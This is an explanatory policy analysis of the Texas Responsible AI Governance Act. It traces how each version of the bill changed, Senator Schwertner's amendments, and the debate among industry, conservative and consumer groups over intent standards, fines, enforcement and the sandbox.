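# The debate over Schwertner's Texas AI act among industry, civil liberties and conservative groups

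## What did the bill say in each version, and what was Schwertner's part?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, bans a short list of deliberate misuses of artificial intelligence, requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and lets companies test new systems under relaxed rules. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote it. Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown who chairs the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce, sponsored it in the Senate. A Senate sponsor presents a House bill, offers amendments and moves its passage. Most of TRAIGA's text came from the House, so calling it "Schwertner's act" is slightly imprecise.

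The bill had four main versions between October 2024 and June 2025. The last two share little with the first two beyond the name, so a complaint about one version often doesn't apply to another.

### Impact and intent

Much of the argument over TRAIGA is about the legal distinction between intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a company in Dallas buys a program that ranks job applications, and the program has learned from the company's past hires to mark down anyone with a gap in employment. It sends 30 of every 100 men to an interview but only 15 of every 100 women, because more of the women took time out to raise children. Nobody wanted that result, but it is still a disparate impact.

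Now suppose the hiring manager asks the vendor to rank women lower. The numbers might still be 30 and 15, but this time someone meant to discriminate. Under an intent standard, only the second company breaks the law. The numbers can still serve as evidence against it, but an investigator also needs something that shows intent, such as the manager's email.

In this example, the vendor is the developer, which builds the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. Choosing whom to interview is a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to things such as a job, credit, housing or health care.

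### The 2024 versions

Capriglione released a first draft on 28 October 2024 without filing it. The draft put broad duties on private businesses that build or use AI for consequential decisions, and the first filed version kept that approach.

That version was HB 1709, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* as he filed it on 23 December 2024. It exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. For everyone else, the duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A system was a "substantial factor" only if decision-makers considered its output, the output was likely to alter the result, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. A résumé score that counted for 40 per cent of a hiring decision would apparently not have qualified if an interview counted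 for the other 60.

A covered developer had to give each deployer a written report on the system's proper uses, known limitations, performance, training data and risks of discrimination, and update it within 30 days of a major change. A covered deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year and another within 90 days of a major change, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the system. Both needed a risk management policy before deployment. Consumers had to be told that they were dealing with AI, what factors it would use in a decision and how humans took part. If a deployer found that its system had discriminated, it had to notify the state and the people affected.

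HB 1709 required "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any condition in which a deployed system creates discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. The definition did not mention intent. Because it covered only discrimination that was already illegal, the bill did not outlaw every disparate impact, but it did add a duty to look for discrimination in advance.

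HB 1709 listed employment among its consequential decisions, but it defined a "consumer" as someone acting in an individual or household context and expressly excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Because the duty of care was owed to consumers, a job applicant's protection was less certain than the list suggests.

HB 1709 also banned some uses outright, and several of those bans applied regardless of purpose. One covered manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting a person's behaviour in a harmful way. Another covered any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Read literally, this includes a general-purpose image generator whose safeguards can fail.

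### The March rewrite and the House

HB 1709 never advanced. It met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups," according to *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) by TCAI, an advocacy group that follows state AI bills. Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, on 14 March 2025.

Capriglione's new *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* dropped the high-risk category and the reports, impact assessments and risk policies that came with it. Only government agencies still had to disclose their AI systems to the public. The bans on social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or characteristics) and on biometric identification now applied only to government. TCAI described the rewritten bill as largely limited to AI that government agencies develop or deploy. That description fits those clauses, but the bans on inciting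 self-harm or crime, on unlawful discrimination and on sexual abuse material also covered private companies. Small companies were included because the rewrite had also removed the small-business exemption.

HB 149 introduced the intent standard. A developer or deployer would break the rule only by acting "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate," and a disparate impact alone would not show that intent. The filed text also added a clause against political viewpoint discrimination, which barred online services from using AI to remove, demote or demonetise users over their political speech.

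HB 149 as filed kept and broadened one consumer right from HB 1709. HB 1709 would have let a consumer appeal a consequential decision by a high-risk system and get an explanation from the deployer. HB 149 extended this right to any AI decision with an adverse impact on the person's health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights. Neither bill said who would hear the appeal or set a deadline, so it is hard to know how much the right would have helped consumers.

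That version lasted less than three weeks. On 2 April the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency approved a substitute text, and its *Bill Analysis* lists the changes. The substitute removed the appeal, the explanation and a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices. It also exempted insurers from the discrimination section and ruled out a private right of action, which would let an injured person sue under the law instead of leaving enforcement to the state.

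The viewpoint clause passed the committee with a new exception for speech that breaks a company's published terms of service. A House floor amendment in the Texas Legislature's archive then replaced the whole clause with a ban on AI built with the "sole intent" of impairing rights under the United States Constitution. LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists the floor amendment of 22 April as Capriglione's, followed by a recorded vote of 147–0. Capriglione therefore removed his own clause before Schwertner's committee had received the bill. The House passed HB 149 on 23 April, 146–3.

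### In Schwertner's chamber

The Business and Commerce Committee heard the bill on 1 May. Schwertner presented it as guardrails that would protect people from potential harm while leaving room for innovation, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). The Dallas Express quoted his summary of the enforcement provisions, under which the attorney general could investigate suspected violations, sue for civil penalties and seek court orders.

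On the Senate floor three weeks later, he called the bill an "outcomes-based approach to the regulation of AI" and said it focused on clearly defined harms, according to Privacy Daily's *Texas Senate Passes Responsible AI Governance Measure* (2025). His description of the harms is fair, but "outcomes-based" is harder to reconcile with the text, because most of the bans on private companies depend on what a developer or deployer intended. For example, the Dallas company whose program passes over women by accident has not violated TRAIGA, despite the bad outcome.

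The bill's official statement of purpose warns that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) repeated that passage almost word for word from the House, although by then the bill's discrimination rule no longer covered inadvertent bias.

The committee approved its own substitute on 20 May by 11 votes to 0. The substitute carries Senator Campbell's name, and Schwertner is listed as the bill's sponsor. In *AI Legislation Heads for Senate Floor*, TCJL, a business-backed group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, credited the committee with exempting both insurers and banks, but only the exemption for banks was new. The House committee's text already exempted insurers. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), as the Senate committee printed it, treats a federally insured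 bank as complying with the discrimination section if it obeys all state and federal banking laws. Neither clause exempts insurers or banks from the rest of the act.

By this stage, the bill also differed from the House committee's text in other ways. Its definition of an AI system no longer required machine learning and covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. It added a ban on intentionally building chatbots that describe sexual conduct while posing as a child. A company that fixed a violation no longer had to tell the consumer who had complained.

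Schwertner's own amendments came on 23 May, and the Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) prints all three. The chamber adopted each without objection.

The first added a sentence to the constitutional rights clause to keep it from being read as creating or expanding a right. The second defined "governmental entity" to exclude hospital districts and public universities. TCAI's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025) interpreted this as exempting those institutions from all of the bill's requirements. But the wording exempts them only from the bans on social scoring and biometric identification, which apply to a "governmental entity". The bans that apply to any "person" have no such exception.

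The third amendment may matter most in practice. It excuses a state agency from a duty under the act in any year for which the legislature has not specifically funded that duty. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note* (2025) put the cost to the state at about $24.9 million through August 2027 and noted that the bill itself appropriated nothing. One duty under the act is the attorney general's online complaint page, due by 1 September 2026. The act lets the attorney general demand information from a company after receiving a complaint through that page. Read literally, the amendment allows a lack of funding to delay the first step of an investigation.

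None of the three amendments touched political viewpoints. The substitute in front of the senators already had the constitutional rights clause in that place.

The Senate then passed the bill 31–0. Privacy Daily reported the count as 30–1, but the journal and the certificate at the end of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* record no votes against. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17, compared with three votes against in April.

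### The enacted law

The final text covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. For private companies, it consists almost entirely of prohibitions. They may not build or deploy AI with the intent to incite suicide, violence or crime or to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole purpose of impairing constitutional rights. The remaining bans cover child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that imitate children. No company has to test its systems for bias, write an assessment or report a failure. The only routine duty that clearly applies to the private sector is in medicine, where a provider who uses AI in a patient's care must tell the patient, normally by the day treatment starts.

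The act also sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test a system for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. The state cannot waive the act's prohibitions for these companies. Cities and counties may not make their own AI rules.

The advisory council and the enforcement rules shrank along with the duties. The table shows both in each of the three filed or enacted texts. The cure period is the time a company has to fix a violation and avoid a suit.

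| | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI council | Ten members, under the governor's office | Ten members, under the Department of Information Resources | Seven members, under the same department |
| Council's powers | Could adopt rules, including ethical standards for AI | Reports and training; no binding rules | Reports and training; no binding rules |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; licensing agencies could punish licence-holders on their own | Attorney general; licensing agencies only on the attorney general's recommendation | As filed, with the attorney general's authority made exclusive and private suits barred |
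| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025. In a statement attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he raised the possibility that federal law might pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. He wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say." He told Texas agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules.

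## Did the 2024 versions ask too much of business?

Free-market groups began campaigning against TRAIGA before Capriglione filed a bill. On 9 December 2024, 24 people from about 20 groups wrote to Texas lawmakers to oppose the October draft. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reprints the letter with the signatories' names, among them Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity. They argued that the draft would burden AI companies with compliance costs, though they gave no estimate, and that it would drive investment out of Texas, hurt small firms and discourage open-source projects.

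Capriglione had already argued the opposite about investment. He said regulation would give investors certainty and more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed to the draft, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. Neither prediction about investment was easy to check, because Colorado, the only state with a comparable law, had not yet begun to enforce it.

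The complaint about small firms was the weakest in the letter, because Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* exempted every small business from both the paperwork and the bans. *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas*, a commentary on HB 1709 from the libertarian Reason Foundation, makes a better version of the argument. It points to mid-sized firms, and to start-ups that hope to outgrow the exemption. The Transparency Coalition (TCAI) replied that such firms could start complying once they had the resources. But the exemption depended on federal size limits, and a firm can exceed those without having a compliance department.

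The open-source complaint was stronger. Both versions exempted open-source developers only if they took reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use their system for high-risk purposes without substantially modifying it. Adam Thierer, who signed the letter, objected in R Street Institute's *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation* that developers can't guarantee what people will do with a system after releasing it. The bill required only reasonable steps, which are less than a guarantee, but it never specified what those steps were.

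The signatories wanted Texas to copy Utah. Americans for Tax Reform quoted Norquist as saying that Utah often governs more in line with its conservative reputation than Texas does. According to Thierer's article, the attraction is Utah's "Learning Laboratory", in which companies and officials agree on relaxed rules while they work out what regulation is needed. The October draft already had a similar sandbox, which Thierer called a sensible step, but he objected to the duties the draft placed on everyone outside it.

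### What HB 1709 fixed and what it made worse

Capriglione filed HB 1709 two weeks after the letter. The bill met some of the objections but also raised the fines and narrowed the open-source exemption.

| | October draft | HB 1709 | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk test | AI is a "contributing factor", meant to be considered alone or with other criteria | AI is a "substantial factor", weighed more heavily than any other | Lighter |
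| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | Lighter |
| Inferring emotions | Banned without consent | No ban | Lighter |
| Private suits | Allowed over banned uses, without damages | None | Lighter |
| Open-source exemption | Developer publishes the model's weights and architecture | Developer also gives detailed information about training data | Heavier |
| Ordinary fine, per uncured violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | Heavier |
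| Fine for a banned use, per violation | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | Heavier |
| Daily fine for continuing | $1,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$40,000 | Heavier |

Some critics of HB 1709 objected to provisions of the October draft that the bill had dropped or changed. Reason Foundation warned that a private right of action would bring a wave of lawsuits like the one over Illinois's biometric privacy law, but HB 1709 did not include one. Even under the October draft, a consumer could win only a court order, a declaration and legal costs, whereas the Illinois law lets people claim damages. Reason also wrote that HB 1709 could cover any AI tool in fields such as hiring and lending "regardless of its actual influence on decision-making." That is roughly true of the October draft, but HB 1709's new "substantial factor" test depended on that influence.

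Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who runs an AI company, attacked the new test in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025). He called it circular because the definition of a substantial factor refers to consequential decisions, but the bill defined those separately, with a list of fields such as housing and insurance. His stronger objection was that the bill gave no guidance on applying the test. A manager who reads a program's score alongside a résumé and interview notes may not know which influenced the decision most.

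Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was a leading supporter of the bill but had the opposite worry. He told Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, that a company could escape the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the program's recommendations, as he said employers had done under New York City's law on AI in hiring. He most wanted to reverse the removal of the "contributing factor" test, the change that had done most to narrow the bill for business.

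The Transparency Coalition's *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025) defended the higher fines on the grounds that Meta, Microsoft and Google could write off smaller ones as a cost of doing business. This is a good reason for a high maximum, but it doesn't explain the $50,000 minimum, which would have been the same for Microsoft as for a regional company just above the small-business limit.

Roberts considered it highly burdensome to keep detailed training records when language models learn from trillions of data points. The Transparency Coalition replied that developers already keep such logs and that other industries have to keep records too. HB 1709 tied the duty to suggestions in a federal risk-management guide, so a developer that already followed the guide would have had little to add.

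### Liability for unintended discrimination

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He wrote about the October draft in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and published a second essay there in January 2025, on HB 1709.

Ball objected mainly that the October draft made companies liable for disparate impact. The draft defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact," so a company could cause it without meaning to. He added that a single case could take a system off the market until someone fixed it. The text largely supports him. A deployer that had reason to think its system broke any requirement had to suspend the system immediately. A distributor, such as a cloud company that offers other firms' models, had to withdraw, disable or recall such a system.

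But the liability was narrower than Ball suggested when he wrote that a plaintiff need only show a disparate impact. The impact also had to violate existing law. Federal employment law, for example, lets an employer defend a hiring test that favours one group by showing that the job requires it. The bill itself required companies to take reasonable care, and both versions presumed that a company had done so if it met its other duties. If the Dallas employer whose program passed over women had completed its assessments and followed its risk policy, the state would have had to overcome the presumption that the employer took reasonable care.

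HB 1709 took the word "impact" out of the definition. Ball welcomed this but thought that disparate impact suits would still be possible, because courts have long allowed them. He also argued that the bill made little sense without them, because a company that only had to avoid deliberate discrimination could simply state in its impact assessment that it wasn't discriminating on purpose. Capriglione's March 2025 rewrite fits this reasoning, since it adopted the intent standard and also dropped the assessments.

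Industry groups questioned whether Texas needed a new discrimination rule. *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, from the trade association NetChoice, called Capriglione's first proposal "a good start" but said that existing discrimination laws already applied to anyone using AI. NetChoice preferred narrow changes, such as making clear that AI-altered sexual images of children are illegal. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that HB 1709 would add a third layer on top of state and federal law.

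The Transparency Coalition replied that existing law focuses on intentional discrimination and so misses unintentional harm from algorithms. This overstated what HB 1709 would have done, because the bill covered only discrimination that was already illegal. The coalition also said the bill would protect people with certain credit scores or rural ZIP codes, which are not normally protected characteristics.

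HB 1709 would have required companies to assess their programs for illegal bias before anyone complained. Job applicants and borrowers rarely see how a program ranked them, so they may have a legal claim without knowing it. Whether this would have been worth the expense depends on how much an assessment costs and how often it finds a problem, and neither side gave figures for these.

### The ban that seemed to cover every chatbot

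The October draft banned any AI system, whatever its purpose, that "infers, or is capable of inferring," a person's emotions without that person's express consent. Ball pointed out that every language model can recognise emotion in writing, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o could also recognise it from a face or a tone of voice.

A second clause banned systems capable of using biometric data, such as a voice recording, to interpret someone's race, sex, politics or religion. Ball imagined recording himself saying that he was a communist and sending the clip to GPT-4o. If the model could understand the recording, the clause would make the model illegal. He concluded that Capriglione had accidentally banned at least one leading AI system, and perhaps all language models.

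This is a fair reading of the draft. A chatbot could ask its user for consent, but not the author of an angry email the user pasted in. Because the ban covered capabilities, a developer couldn't comply just by telling the model not to comment on anyone's mood.

HB 1709 dropped the emotion clause and limited the biometric clause to systems with the "specific purpose" of inferring such traits. The Reason and Bloomberg Government commentaries still listed emotion recognition among the bill's restrictions. Meyer reported in January that critics thought HB 1709 might outlaw GPT-4o. By then the best argument for that view was another clause, which banned systems "capable of producing" sexual deepfakes. Scherer, who supported most of the bill, thought this clause raised free-speech concerns.

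### The council's power to make rules

Both 2024 versions let the AI council adopt "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment." Ball argued that these standards would have the force of law, letting one agency regulate almost any use of AI in Texas. In his second essay, he predicted that special interests would capture the council.

Ball was right that "ethical" set almost no limit, and neither version defined it. But the council could adopt only rules "necessary to administer its duties," and they had to align with existing state law. In the Texas Legislature's text of HB 1709, the fines were for violations of the chapter on developers and deployers, while the council's rules came under a separate chapter with no penalties of its own. The bill gave enforcement power to the attorney general and, for some violations, to licensing agencies, although Ball also listed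 the council as an enforcer. A court might have read the council's powers broadly, but the council probably could not have punished a company for breaking an ethical standard.

Ball also predicted that the duty of care would lead AI companies to censor their models to avoid offending anyone. HB 1709's duty concerned unlawful discrimination by high-risk systems, so a chatbot that told an offensive joke would not have violated it. A cautious company might still have restricted its chatbot.

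### Ball's hiring example

To show how far HB 1709 reached, Ball described a company that wants to hire one person and uses AI for seven tasks:

- writing the job description
- advertising the job on social media
- screening out bots
- filtering applicants
- contacting candidates and scheduling interviews
- extracting information from résumés
- setting the salary

He assumed a different system for each task and concluded that each system would need its own impact assessment. The company could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million if it failed to write the assessments, perhaps because it hadn't heard of the law, or if it didn't follow its own policies.

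The lower figure is seven violations at the minimum fine of $50,000. Seven at the maximum of $100,000 come to $700,000, which is half of Ball's upper figure, and he doesn't explain the difference. He may have counted two violations per system, such as a missing assessment and a breach of the risk policy (7 × 2 × $100,000). Or he may have used the $200,000 maximum for banned uses (7 × $200,000), though none of the seven tasks was banned. Under the October draft, seven ordinary violations would have cost $35,000 to $70,000.

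Most of the seven tasks probably wouldn't have counted. A program that rejects most applicants could outweigh every other factor in a hiring decision, and one that sets the salary could do the same for the terms of the job. A program that schedules interviews is much less likely to. If only filtering and salary counted, one violation for each would cost a total of $100,000 to $200,000. Even those two are uncertain, because job applicants may not have counted as consumers under HB 1709.

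The attorney general also had to give a company 30 days' notice and could not fine it for a missing assessment if it fixed the problem in time. A company that hadn't heard of the law could therefore have written its assessments late and paid no fine. It could also have used one assessment for several comparable systems. But Ball's total leaves out the daily fines for a company that carried on after the state found it in violation. At the maximum rate, those fines alone would reach $1.4 million in 35 days.

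For a company that complied, the burden would have been the paperwork. Ball expected companies to rewrite it constantly, because developers update the leading models almost monthly. But apart from the yearly assessment, HB 1709 required a new one only after a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination." The company would still have had to decide whether each update did that, and a business that buys its AI from a vendor may not know what the vendor changed.

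### Did an outside group write the bill?

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank funded mostly by the private sector, named Capriglione as a steering committee member of a working group it had convened for more than 200 state lawmakers. Other members had introduced similar bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia. Ball inferred that a well-funded organisation had drafted the core of TRAIGA, and later described the forum as a progressive group importing European-style law.

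Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, replied on 25 February 2025 that the forum had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. He said that lawmakers set the working group's agenda, and that Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He also announced that the forum would stop supporting the working group. Senator Ted Cruz later challenged the forum's claim to be neutral, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

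The working group influenced the bill. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reported that HB 1709 borrowed from a framework that emerged from the group. But Ball gave no direct evidence that the forum's staff wrote any of it, and he acknowledged finding little information about who took part.

### The opposition after the rewrite

Capriglione at first defended HB 1709, telling Pluribus News in February 2025 that Texans had "valid reasons" to demand accountability over algorithmic bias and censorship. A month later he replaced the bill. The Transparency Coalition's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) blamed the technology lobby, which it said had become more determined to defeat AI rules after President Trump took office in January. Capriglione himself said he hadn't wanted to be "overburdensome" and had listened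 to industry, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

Most of the organised opposition then disappeared. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) for the House hearing on 26 March lists one witness against the bill, Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the Texas Association of Business testified as neutral. In his testimony, Czerniawski (2025) applauded Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and objected mainly to the new clause on political viewpoints. The list slightly understates the opposition, because NetChoice also sent the committee written testimony against the bill.

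The House removed the viewpoint clause in April. At the Senate hearing on 1 May, nobody testified or registered against HB 149, according to the Texas Legislature's Senate *Witness List HB 149* (2025). Americans for Prosperity, the only group from the December letter to appear on either chamber's list, registered as neutral and did not testify.

Other conservatives supported the bill openly. The Texas Public Policy Foundation testified for it in both chambers, and Cicero Action did so in the House. The foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praised the bill's sandbox, regulatory certainty and protection against expensive lawsuits. Thierer didn't testify. He had called the rewrite "a sensible course correction" in March, but when the bill passed he told Pluribus News for *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* that it was still excessive.

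## Is the enacted law toothless, or still too broad?

The rewritten TRAIGA drew opposite complaints, often about the same provision. Business and free-market groups thought the attorney general had too much power and the bans were too vague. Consumer advocates thought companies would rarely face consequences.

The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) contains written comments on HB 149 from three trade groups and one private individual, but none from the ACLU of Texas, EPIC, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen or any other civil liberties group. Most of the argument that the law is too weak comes from TCAI and two smaller Texas groups, EFF-Austin and Texas Appleseed.

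### Proving intent

NetChoice told the House committee that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would make developers and deployers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. On NetChoice's reading, the state could blame a developer if, for example, someone tricked its chatbot into helping plan a burglary.

The enacted law still doesn't define intent, but it bars courts from holding a company liable because "another person" used its system in a prohibited way.

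The Transparency Coalition had the opposite concern, that intent to cause harm would be "very hard to prove" under the bill as filed. Two of the enacted bans are even harder to enforce because they require "sole intent". One covers systems for making child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and the other covers systems meant to impair constitutional rights. If most people use an image generator for birthday cards, its developer probably hasn't violated the first ban, even if it knows that some users make deepfakes.

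Ferraro and Saber (2025), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, advised companies in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* to record each system's purpose as protection against claims of bad intent. This advice is easy to follow, but a company that intends to discriminate can also record an innocent purpose, so the Transparency Coalition's objection is stronger than NetChoice's.

### One enforcer with wide discretion

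Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, told The Texas Tribune that he liked the bill's focus on "real harms". But he said that laws like this often amount to "nice words and sentiments", and that citizens must be able to sue if the laws are to have teeth.

TCJL, the business-backed group, was pleased that citizens could not sue but objected to leaving enforcement to an elected attorney general. It wanted an agency to write detailed rules in consultation with business, and predicted that Texas would instead get "one-off lawsuits aimed at picking off the villain of the week."

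David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation defended both choices. He told the Tribune that the bill gave companies clear rules and protected them from a "litigious hellscape", while consumers could complain online to the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town".

TCJL feared that an attorney general might abuse the law. In its example, an employer's AI system screens out an applicant for belonging to a group whose beliefs clash with the employer's, and the state calls this a violation of the applicant's First Amendment rights. Such a case would probably fail, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and Schwertner's first amendment to the bill keeps TRAIGA's constitutional clause from creating new rights. If the group were a church, existing law against religious discrimination in hiring would already forbid the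 rejection.

TCJL was more persuasive about what could happen before a case reached court. Ferraro and Saber point out that a single unsworn complaint lets the attorney general demand information from a company without reasonable suspicion. The demand can cover a system's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations and safeguards, and other documents reasonably needed for the investigation. If one Texan complained that a chatbot was censoring political speech, both its developer and the company offering it could receive demands, even though the complaint had little chance of succeeding.

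Punishing a company is much harder than investigating one, because of the intent standard, the 60-day cure period and several defences. Ferraro and Saber expected the law to expose many companies to review but few to punishment. If they are right, TCJL's worry about investigations and Welch's doubt that they would lead to much were both justified.

The Texas Supreme Court has since upheld the attorney general's power to demand information under the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026). Demands under TRAIGA follow a separate procedure, so the ruling doesn't settle how broad they can be, but companies now have less reason to expect a court to block them.

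### The clause on political viewpoints

NetChoice said the filed bill's viewpoint clause, which limited how online services could use AI to moderate political speech, would reopen the fight over HB 20, a Texas law that limits how social media companies moderate posts. NetChoice had challenged HB 20, and the US Supreme Court decided that case together with a Florida case in 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feed. The Court did not strike down either law but sent both cases back to the lower courts.

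Czerniawski, of Americans for Prosperity, also thought the clause conflicted with *Moody* and warned that taxpayers would have to pay to defend it. He preferred laws that stop the government from pressuring platforms to take down posts. He saw a contradiction between protecting political viewpoints and stating that a disparate impact alone doesn't prove discrimination, though a law can protect those viewpoints and still punish only deliberate discrimination.

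The constitutional objection was strong, at least for social media feeds. The clause also had an odd gap because it restricted moderation by AI but not by people, so an employee could have deleted a post that the platform's AI was barred from removing.

The enacted law doesn't contain the clause, so the objection no longer applies. The "sole intent" ban that replaced it does little to restrict private moderation. A platform that removes posts to please advertisers has another purpose, and the First Amendment also doesn't bind private platforms.

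### The sandbox and the $25 million

Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed told senators that her group didn't necessarily oppose HB 149 but was concerned about oversight of the regulatory sandbox. According to The Dallas Express, she suggested that the state's AI council should be able to examine participating companies, because it "could be hard to see" bad practices before they hurt people.

The legislature didn't give the council that power. Companies must instead send the state quarterly reports on their systems' performance, risks and user feedback. The council can recommend removing a company, but it relies heavily on the company's own reports. The Texas e-Health Alliance, a trade group, had asked in written comments whether even quarterly reports were necessary.

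Ferraro and Saber call the sandbox "only a shallow safe harbor" because TRAIGA's bans still apply inside it. But most of those bans require intent. A company could harm people through a careless test without violating any of them, and the state could not punish the company for breaking a rule the sandbox had waived. This supports Baddour's case for closer oversight.

Texas Policy Research, a group that rates bills on limited-government principles, recommended "Vote No; Amend". Its analysis, Texas Policy Research's *HB 149*, objected to the $25 million cost and to more than $10 million a year after August 2027. The estimate included 12 new employees for the attorney general and eight for the Department of Information Resources. The group proposed several changes, none of which are in the enacted law:

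- lighter rules for small firms, such as those with fewer than 25 employees
- an exemption from enforcement for non-commercial open-source developers
- information demands only for deployed systems suspected of causing harm
- a vote within five years on whether to renew the enforcement powers

The first and third address a real problem, because answering even one demand could be expensive for a small company without a lawyer. Other parts of the analysis are less reliable. It states that the House committee's version had no sandbox, then counts the sandbox among the main costs. It also warns that the biometric rules could interfere with ordinary AI training, but the enacted law exempts training from the state's biometric consent rule unless someone uses the system to identify specific people.

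Texas Policy Research repeated its objections in a 2026 follow-up, *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, but named no company that the law had burdened.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose an employer in Houston uses an AI program to screen job applications, and it rejects 60% of applicants over 50 but only 30% of younger ones. Nobody asked for this result, and investigators find no evidence that anyone intended it.

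The employer hasn't violated TRAIGA, because the disparity alone doesn't show intent.

The outcome is less clear if the head of hiring sees the numbers and keeps using the program because it saves money, since TRAIGA doesn't specify whether knowing about a disparity counts as intending it. In constitutional equal protection cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that officials acted because of a disparity and not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts read TRAIGA the same way, the employer would still not be liable.

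Job applicants probably can't use the complaint page, because it is for "consumers" and the enacted law kept HB 1709's employment exclusion. The discrimination ban still covers hiring, and a relative could perhaps complain instead, since the law doesn't require the complainant to be the victim. But the applicant may never suspect that a program discriminated against them. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that private employers don't have to tell applicants they use AI.

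Now suppose an investigator finds a message in which the hiring manager told the vendor to reject older people. This would be strong evidence of intent, but the attorney general would still have to notify the employer and wait 60 days before suing. If the employer removed the filter, documented the fix and changed its policies to prevent a repeat, the state could not sue. The rejected applicants would get nothing. Even if the employer were fined under TRAIGA, the money would go to the state.

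The employer might also escape liability by finding the violation itself. TRAIGA protects a company that discovers a violation through testing or through feedback from someone who believes a violation occurred. It also protects a company that discovers one in an internal review, if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile.

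Ferraro and Saber treat following a framework as a defence in itself. The text seems narrower, because the company must also have discovered the violation through its review. But the defence is surprisingly broad in another respect. Read literally, it could count a rejected applicant's complaint as feedback that protects the employer, and it doesn't require the employer to stop discriminating. A court might well reject that reading.

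If the employer neither fixed the violation nor had a defence, it would be fined $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considered curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considered uncurable. A continuing violation would add $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Tribune's figure of up to $100,000 matches the separate penalty that a licensing agency can impose if the attorney general recommends it.

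TRAIGA doesn't define "uncurable". The employer could offer to reconsider everyone it had rejected, but the state could reply that the jobs were gone. It also isn't clear how to count violations. The law bans deploying a system with intent to discriminate, which suggests one violation for the whole program, but the state could try to count each applicant separately.

Existing civil rights law may give the applicants more protection. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers people aged 40 and over, and since 2005 the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under it. These claims don't require proof of intent, although an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

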